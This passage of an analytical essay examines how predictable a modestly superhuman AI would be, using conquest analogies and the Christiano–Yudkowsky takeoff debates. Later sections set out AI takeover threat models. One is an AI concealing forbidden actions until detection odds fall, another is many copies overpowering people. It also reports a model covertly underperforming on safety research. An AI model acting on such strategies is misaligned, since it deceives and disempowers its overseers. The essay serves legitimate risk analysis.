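The 2014 experiment did not directly test prediction between species, because no chimpanzee played against a person. However, a player at equilibrium gives even a much more intelligent opponent nothing to exploit, so people's general superiority over chimpanzees does not guarantee them an advantage in every domain.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

First encounters between human societies offer a comparison in which the two sides' brains were almost the same. In an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo described three conquests from the early sixteenth century as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec (Mexica) empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argued that they succeeded with technology and cunning only somewhat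 better than their opponents'.

| | Cortés, 1519–1521 | Pizarro, from 1532 | Afonso, 1506–1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Weapons | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the defenders | The same | Better ships, armour and cannon, but sometimes fewer cannon |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | An epidemic already under way | No part in the result |
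| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals | Crucial in many battles |
| Earlier experience | Spanish conquest of the Canary Islands | Cortés's example | A century of Portuguese conquests and forts around Africa |

The defenders' worst mistakes often involved enemy actions that they could easily have imagined. Pizarro said he came in peace, and the Inca emperor let him approach. The Inca apparently did not expect so few men to seize a ruler whose army was nearby. They then obeyed the captive emperor's orders for months, expecting this to keep him safe, but Pizarro killed him anyway. In Mexico, the Spanish later broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them win. Kidnapping and betrayal are familiar everywhere, so the defenders had probably underestimated how likely these actions were, as the novices did when they rated an expert's move too low.

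The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of the Spaniards' horses and guns. But they soon learned that armoured men could be killed, and a later Inca rebellion wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The defenders also forecast the outcome poorly. Someone who compared the sizes of the armies would have expected the Aztecs to win, just as Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo.

A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo replied to similar objections that the disease arrived after Cortés had already captured the emperor, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that the final battle was still hard. Smallpox may have mattered less for these reasons, but it still played a role, because an epidemic can destroy a society's leadership and leave openings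 for an invader. Afonso's campaign does not have this confounding factor, though he wanted only a string of ports and had superior ships for taking them.

None of the three cases is good evidence of a gap in intellect. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* describes the Mexica as advanced in mathematics, astronomy and engineering. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and inferred that the Spanish also had better strategy and diplomacy. But he traced this advantage to experience, since Pizarro could copy Cortés's methods and the Inca had no account of the conquest of Mexico to warn them.

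To apply these cases to AI, Kokotajlo had to assume that superior intelligence could give the same benefits as experience. That may be true for some tasks, but the conquests do not test it. They do show that a force can win with a modest overall advantage, and that its opponents may not know about the advantage until it is too late. Japan's history suggests that information can help the weaker side. In the 1850s, Japan faced Western powers with much better weapons, but it knew something of how they had treated other countries and had time to copy their methods, and it escaped conquest.

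### An air conditioner in 1517

Strong uncontainability means that a strategy relies on facts the predictor lacks. Yudkowsky's example is showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house.

Steadman's *renaissance air conditioning* describes a cooling system at the Villa d'Este, near Rome, in the 1560s. Water rose in a tank under a room and pushed cool air out through the mouths of sculpted heads. A builder in 1517 might never have thought of this, but could have seen why it would work, since water entering a closed tank obviously forces out the air.

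A modern air conditioner works in four steps:

1. A compressor squeezes a gas, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors.
2. The hot gas loses heat to the outdoor air and condenses into a liquid.
3. The liquid flows into the house, where it evaporates and absorbs heat from the rooms.
4. The gas returns to the compressor.

The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series about invention, points out that the liquid in an air conditioner is at least as warm as the outdoor air when it enters the house. Someone who did not know how pressure and evaporation affect temperature would expect this to heat the house on a hot day. Thinking harder about the air conditioner's blueprint would probably make them more confident that it would fail.

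People in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people today, so the builder's difficulty comes from missing knowledge. A quick lesson about pressure and temperature would let a clever builder see why the machine works. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves already knew every rule of chess and could follow many of its ideas. Strong uncontainability can therefore arise from a gap in knowledge between equally good reasoners, and a large gap in reasoning need not cause it.

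Reasoning ability still matters indirectly, because better reasoners may discover new facts sooner. The builder could have learned something about pressure by pumping air into a sealed vessel and feeling it grow warm. But discovering most new facts about the physical world requires an experiment, and an observer who sees the results can narrow the gap. An AI that learned from human writing also starts with much of the same knowledge as the people predicting it. To become strongly uncontainable for them, it would have to discover something new or use existing knowledge that those particular people lacked.

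Some domains have more left to discover than others. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by mixing chemicals. Human psychology has many more undiscovered rules, so a smarter agent's strategy for influencing people is more likely to rely on something those people would not believe.

### Ideas that people may be unable to form

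The builder in 1517 could have learned the missing physics. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks whether some knowledge is permanently out of reach. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand the answers to our questions about the universe, or even form the idea of a question. Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality requires other ideas, as basic as that one, that human brains can never form.

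Wolpert finds it suspicious that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. An ant might be equally impressed that scent trails could describe everything it had noticed. Culture and computers have greatly extended human abilities, but he doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of thought.

He also offers a rough statistical argument. Every other species is unable to understand some of our science, so we probably have limits of our own. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n species examined so far have a limitation, the probability that the next one has it too is

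(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Humans may well have permanent limits, but counting other species is weak evidence for them. A calculation based on a billion species makes such limits almost certain, but it treats people as just another species. The same calculation would have made it almost certain that early humans would never build a rocket, since no other species had built one.

By contrast, *are human brains universal* suggests that human brains, unlike chimpanzee brains, can learn to solve any kind of real-world problem, so a superior mind would only be faster or more efficient. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people can reason about the limits of minds far larger than their own, while chimpanzees cannot reason in a comparable way about people. For example, if computers surrounded two stars four light years apart, a question and its answer would take at least eight years to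 travel between them.

Such limits make a vastly superior agent partly predictable, provided the predictor's physics is right. But knowing how fast signals can travel, for example, would not help anyone guess the content of the computers' messages.

Wolpert expects future technology to become unpredictable through many interacting systems rather than a single supreme mind. He cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs sent the Dow Jones share index down about 1,000 points within minutes. Each program was far less capable than the people who built it, so this kind of unpredictability does not require a smarter agent.

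### The size of the gap in each case

These comparisons vary widely in how large a cognitive gap they involve and how well they separate it from other advantages.

| Comparison | Gap in reasoning ability | Other important differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and modern people | Very large | Language, tools and accumulated knowledge |
| Chimpanzees and people in two-button games | Equally large in general, but absent or reversed at this task | Practice, kinship and a ban on talking |
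| Conquerors and defenders | No evidence of one | Weapons, disease, allies and experience |
| A builder in 1517 and an engineer today | Essentially none | Five centuries of discoveries |
| Paramecia and people | Too large to measure | Almost everything |

The two-button games come closest to isolating a cognitive gap, but only by removing nearly everything that makes people hard for chimpanzees to predict. None of the comparisons involves an agent that starts with the same knowledge as its predictors but reasons somewhat better. Chess does, but in a closed domain.

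## Whether the first transformative AI will be only modestly superhuman

The first transformative AI may be an agent of this kind, since it will probably have learned from human writing and may be only modestly superhuman. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A modestly superhuman AI would be better than the best human experts at the tasks that matter, but only by about as much as top experts are better than good ones. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* discusses a similar stage, at which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks.

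If the graded reading of Vinge's principle is right, people should be able to predict much of what such an AI does. The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves fairly continuously, so slightly weaker systems come before any very powerful one.
2. The first systems able to transform the world will therefore exceed people only modestly at the relevant tasks.
3. An agent becomes less predictable as the capability gap grows.
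4. People will therefore be able to predict these systems well enough to manage them, and can use them to prepare for stronger ones.

Much of this comes from Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) that AI will get gradually better at improving itself, without crossing a crucial threshold. He expected its speed and low cost to transform the world well before it understood most things better than people do. He also thought AI would greatly help with alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend, before it became catastrophically dangerous. Christiano did not connect this to Vinge's principle. The claim that unpredictability grows with the capability gap comes from other sources, including Yampolskiy's rule of thumb and the chess records.

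Richard Ngo held a similar view in a series of debates with Yudkowsky in 2021. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research while the trend he was describing continued, and he thought Yudkowsky did not expect this. Nate Soares, who now leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, joined one of the conversations. Soares thought the two might disagree mainly about whether there would be a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition", a period in which people could study AI before it became dangerous.

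### Whether progress is continuous

Christiano defined gradual progress in measurable terms in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), so the economy would be changing dramatically before the most powerful AI arrived.

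Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He objected that an early system can contain most of the technology of a later one and have almost none of its effects. He argued that no company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. He thought the difference between chimpanzees and people showed the same thing.

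He also compared an AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements. If k is 0.999, a single improvement starts a chain with an average total of

1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

improvements, and then the chain dies out. If k is 1.001, the expected total grows without limit. A change of 0.2 per cent in k is enough to change the outcome completely.

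The comparison shows that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect on the final result, but not that the result will arrive quickly. With k at 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes about 693 rounds to double. Rounds in a reactor last a tiny fraction of a second. If a round of AI research took a week, doubling would take 13 years. A sudden leap would require k to be well above 1 or the rounds to be very short.

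Christiano replied that if one AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month. He expected AI at some point to double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three. If the time kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

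Real research would run into limits before then, such as how fast factories can make chips. Even so, progress could be continuous in Christiano's sense and still take AI from modestly to vastly superhuman in about a year. Intermediate systems would exist, but people might not have long to study them.

That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that had just reached good scores on Atari video games after about two hours of play. By one estimate, it needed only a quarter as much play as the most efficient version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier program. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view. Christiano answered that earlier programs had probably improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising, especially on a problem few people were working on.

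When Yudkowsky asked, Christiano agreed that his view required the research leading to transformative AI to be in the mainstream. He expected such research to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and said that a major application coming from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. This expectation has held up well so far, since the leading models of 2026 come from the most crowded and heavily funded kind of AI research. Yudkowsky had already conceded to Ngo that he had overlooked how far AI could get through more computing power alone, without improving itself. In another conversation with Ngo, he called OpenAI's GPT-3 some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

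### How quickly AI passes people

MIRI's *The Problem* gives a different reason to doubt that the first transformative AI will be only modestly superhuman. It argues that once AI can do a task at all, it soon becomes far better at it than any person. If so, AI might spend very little time at a modestly superhuman level.

The history of games only partly supports this claim. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, but no program won a match against a reigning world champion until 1997. Go programs took about seven years to get from strong amateur level to beating Lee Sedol. These intervals are short compared with the history of either game, but a researcher would have had years to study the intermediate programs.

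How sudden the change looks also depends on what counts as doing the task. Suppose a hospital will use an AI to read scans only if it misses fewer than 5 per cent of tumours. The share it misses falls from 8 to 6 to 4 per cent over three years. The hospital then goes from never using the AI to using it for every scan, because it is cheap and does not get tired. The hospital's purchases would suggest a sudden jump in ability, although yearly tests of the AI would show steady improvement.

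In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restate the case that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, and that people will get only one real attempt at controlling it. Collier objects in *More Was Possible* that this depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book's introduction covers in only two sentences. Collier points out that AI has followed fairly predictable trends and has spent plenty of time between the "village idiot" and Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost at once.

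Yudkowsky says his arguments do not need a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI capability. Collier disagrees, because if progress were continuous, people could learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. But part of Yudkowsky's case would hold even then. However much experience people gain with weaker AI, there will still be a first time that they face one able to defeat them, and their methods have to work that time. Gradual progress helps only if the lessons from weaker systems still apply to the stronger one.

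In the review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper accepts that people could not contain an AI with a large enough advantage. Piper compares people to a five-year-old who plans to lock a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream. The plan fails because the child does not know what it takes to trap an adult. But Piper thinks the book's weakest claim is that a lab might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and guesses that current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent only in some respects. A parent's advantage over a five-year-old is far more than modest, so the comparison applies only if AI gets that far ahead.

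### The pace of progress in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best model's score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to its brief of 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a gain of five points would take a little over four months:

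5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3

The record was above the trend, but within about a week, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Christiano's view predicts this kind of close competition in a crowded field.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had looked for signs that AI was speeding up its own development and found no significant effect, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

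AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose coding takes up 30 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73 per cent as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of only

1 / (0.70 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37

The other 70 per cent might consist of choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. AI would have to speed up those tasks too to double the pace of research.

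A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the same lab, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, which The News International reported, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an internal measurement, but this one may reflect newer models. The estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed suggests that the effect could also differ between companies. Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, so even a confirmed doubling would not show that he was wrong about continuity, but it would mean that the period in which AI is only modestly superhuman might be short.

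### Whether behaviour changes as gradually as ability

An AI's behaviour might change abruptly even if its abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that wants to do something its operators would forbid. It waits while it can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, and acts once it is certain that it can hide everything.

A simple calculation shows how a small improvement could produce this change. Let p be the AI's chance of hiding a forbidden action, and suppose that discovery would cost it 19 times as much as success would gain. Acting is worthwhile only if

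p − 19(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.95

An AI behaves perfectly when its chance of success is 94 per cent but not when it is 96 per cent. Observers who tested a series of slightly weaker versions would see good behaviour every time and might confidently expect it to continue. They could predict the change if they knew the AI's goal and how good it was at hiding, but they could not learn either from good behaviour alone.

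Christiano gave two reasons to be less worried. Developers constantly train AI to produce impressive results, which selects against systems that hold back their abilities. Researchers can also study deceptive behaviour in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous. The first reason applies better to hidden abilities than to hidden goals, because an AI could do impressive work while it waited for a safe chance to disobey. The second is more promising, if weaker systems deceive people in similar ways to stronger ones.

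Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how strange an AI's thinking would be. Christiano described Yudkowsky as fairly confident that AI would be very alien and would understand many things people do not, but he himself thought this was very unclear. He suggested that AI might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, and might do science through explicit reasoning that people could recognise. If so, a person could often predict an AI by asking what an excellent human expert would do. An equally capable AI that reached its conclusions in unfamiliar ways could be much harder to predict. Predictability therefore depends on how an AI thinks as well as on the size of the gap, even in a single domain.

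### How a modest advantage can add up

Christiano expected an early transformation because AI is fast and cheap, but those qualities also increase a modest advantage. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a hypothetical in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. Together they would do 100,000 years of research in one year. If their supervisors took a weekend off, each copy would have the equivalent of 20 days to work unsupervised.

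People might understand every step one copy takes and still lose track of the group. If the copies make a million decisions a day and supervisors correctly predict 99.99 per cent of them, the supervisors will still be surprised 100 times a day, and they may not know which surprises matter.

A large group could also find ideas that a single copy would almost always miss. If each copy has one chance in 1,000 of thinking of a strategy that no person has considered, and the copies think independently, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 will find it is

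1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

Copies of one model would be far from independent, because they share the same training and tend to overlook the same things. The true chance would therefore be lower than if they were independent, perhaps much lower. Someone who had tested only one copy could still badly underestimate what the group might do. Using some copies to check the others could reduce this problem, if people could trust the copies doing the checking.

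An average can also hide a large advantage in one domain. If an AI matches the best human expert's Elo ratings in nine domains and leads by 1,000 points in a tenth, its average lead is only 100 points. A 100-point lead in a single rating would mean an expected score of 64 per cent, but the AI's expected score in the tenth domain is 99.7 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index is also a kind of average, so it could rise steadily even if a single ability jumped suddenly. This is a realistic concern because current models have uneven abilities.

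Even an AI with only a modest lead in other areas could distort people's forecasts of it if it became superhuman at persuasion before research. Christiano reported that Yudkowsky expects any AI capable of decisive action to be very good at manipulating people as well. Christiano thought that a mind with a human-like range of abilities might become superhuman at research and persuasion at about the same time. But he thought research was much more likely to come first if developers wanted that, partly because they would train AI mainly for research and give it research tools.

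### Whether predictable systems would be manageable

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He expected the computers that trained the first human-level AI to be able to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. In round figures, if training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, the same computing power could run a single copy for

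10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for one year each. If so many capable agents worked together against people, they could earn money, recruit human helpers and secure computers that nobody could switch off.

The estimate depends on human-level AI needing far more computing power to train than to run. The wider argument also assumes that the copies would share a goal and cooperate. But they would not have to do anything humans couldn't imagine. Observers could predict what each copy would do, correctly forecast a takeover and still lack the time or power to stop it, just as a club player can know that a grandmaster will win and be unable to prevent it.

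Christiano thinks AI could be dangerous even if progress is gradual. In 2022 he agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI catastrophe might well look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for people to resist. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, and perhaps months, of AI starting to have large effects. According to Forbes Australia, he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He is concerned that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

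More hopefully, people might use the first capable systems to make later ones safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests starting with AI that people can trust to do research projects that would take a human expert a year. People would ask it to build a trustworthy successor for two-year projects, that successor would build another, and so on, so no system would have to control one much more capable than itself. A weaker system could still grade a stronger one if it had information the stronger one lacked, such as the outcomes of events the stronger one was trying to forecast.

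This plan keeps each capability gap small, but errors could accumulate. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of going well, and failures are independent and permanent, the chance that ten handovers all go well is about 60 per cent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If each has a 99 per cent chance, the figure is about 90 per cent. Later systems might find and repair earlier mistakes, which would improve the odds, but they might also inherit a flaw that no system in the chain notices.

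Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan to have AI solve the alignment problem because they think a merely human-level AI could not solve it, and an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. One reply is that the first AI doesn't have to surpass human geniuses, because thousands of copies that can each do a year's research might achieve enough together. This reply addresses the objection about ability better than the one about trust, since the same large group could be dangerous if it had the wrong goals.

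People would also have to judge the research these systems produced. Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. That is less true of alignment research, where experts often disagree. One reader of the reply recalled an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to hold a ball. The hand learned only to appear to hold it, because this was easier and its graders could not tell the difference. An AI could learn to write convincing but mistaken safety research in the same way.

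In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers alignment research an especially important use of AI labour and tries to distinguish the ways automating it could fail. One possible failure has already appeared in a mild form. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

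### What each side expects to see

The 2021 debates contain some predictions that later events can test.

| | Christiano expects | Yudkowsky expects | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the decisive AI | A crowded, heavily funded field | Possibly a strange prototype that few people worked on | The leading models come from a crowded field |
| World economy beforehand | Very rapid growth, with output doubling in four years | Growth close to its usual trend | No growth of that kind |
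| AI's part in AI research | A gradual increase, over years | Possibly a sudden rise after a threshold | Wide use, but conflicting reports of a speed-up |
| Warnings from weaker systems | Earlier systems that can do nearly the same things | Warnings that people miss, or systems that wait | Some mild failures, including hidden underperformance |

Slow economic growth is weak evidence for either view. Yudkowsky attributed it mainly to regulation and slow institutions. He thought AI could design a vaccine in an hour and people could still wait years for permission to use it. Christiano would expect rapid growth only once AI was close to its most powerful stage, and AI may not be that close yet.

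Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little before the end. Yudkowsky replied that most of the future is hard to predict. He also said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI had become a big deal but nothing more dramatic had happened. Christiano made riskier forecasts, so he deserves more credit for those that have come true. But Yudkowsky's view also allows for ordinary progress before a sudden leap, so several years of ordinary progress are only modest evidence against it. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* combines the two views, expecting gradual and predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence.

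How long AI stays near human level would be a more useful test. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a "superhuman gap" that starts when AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. By that definition, the gap had probably not started by late 2026, since in Epoch AI's tests the best models still fell short of the standard for an employee.
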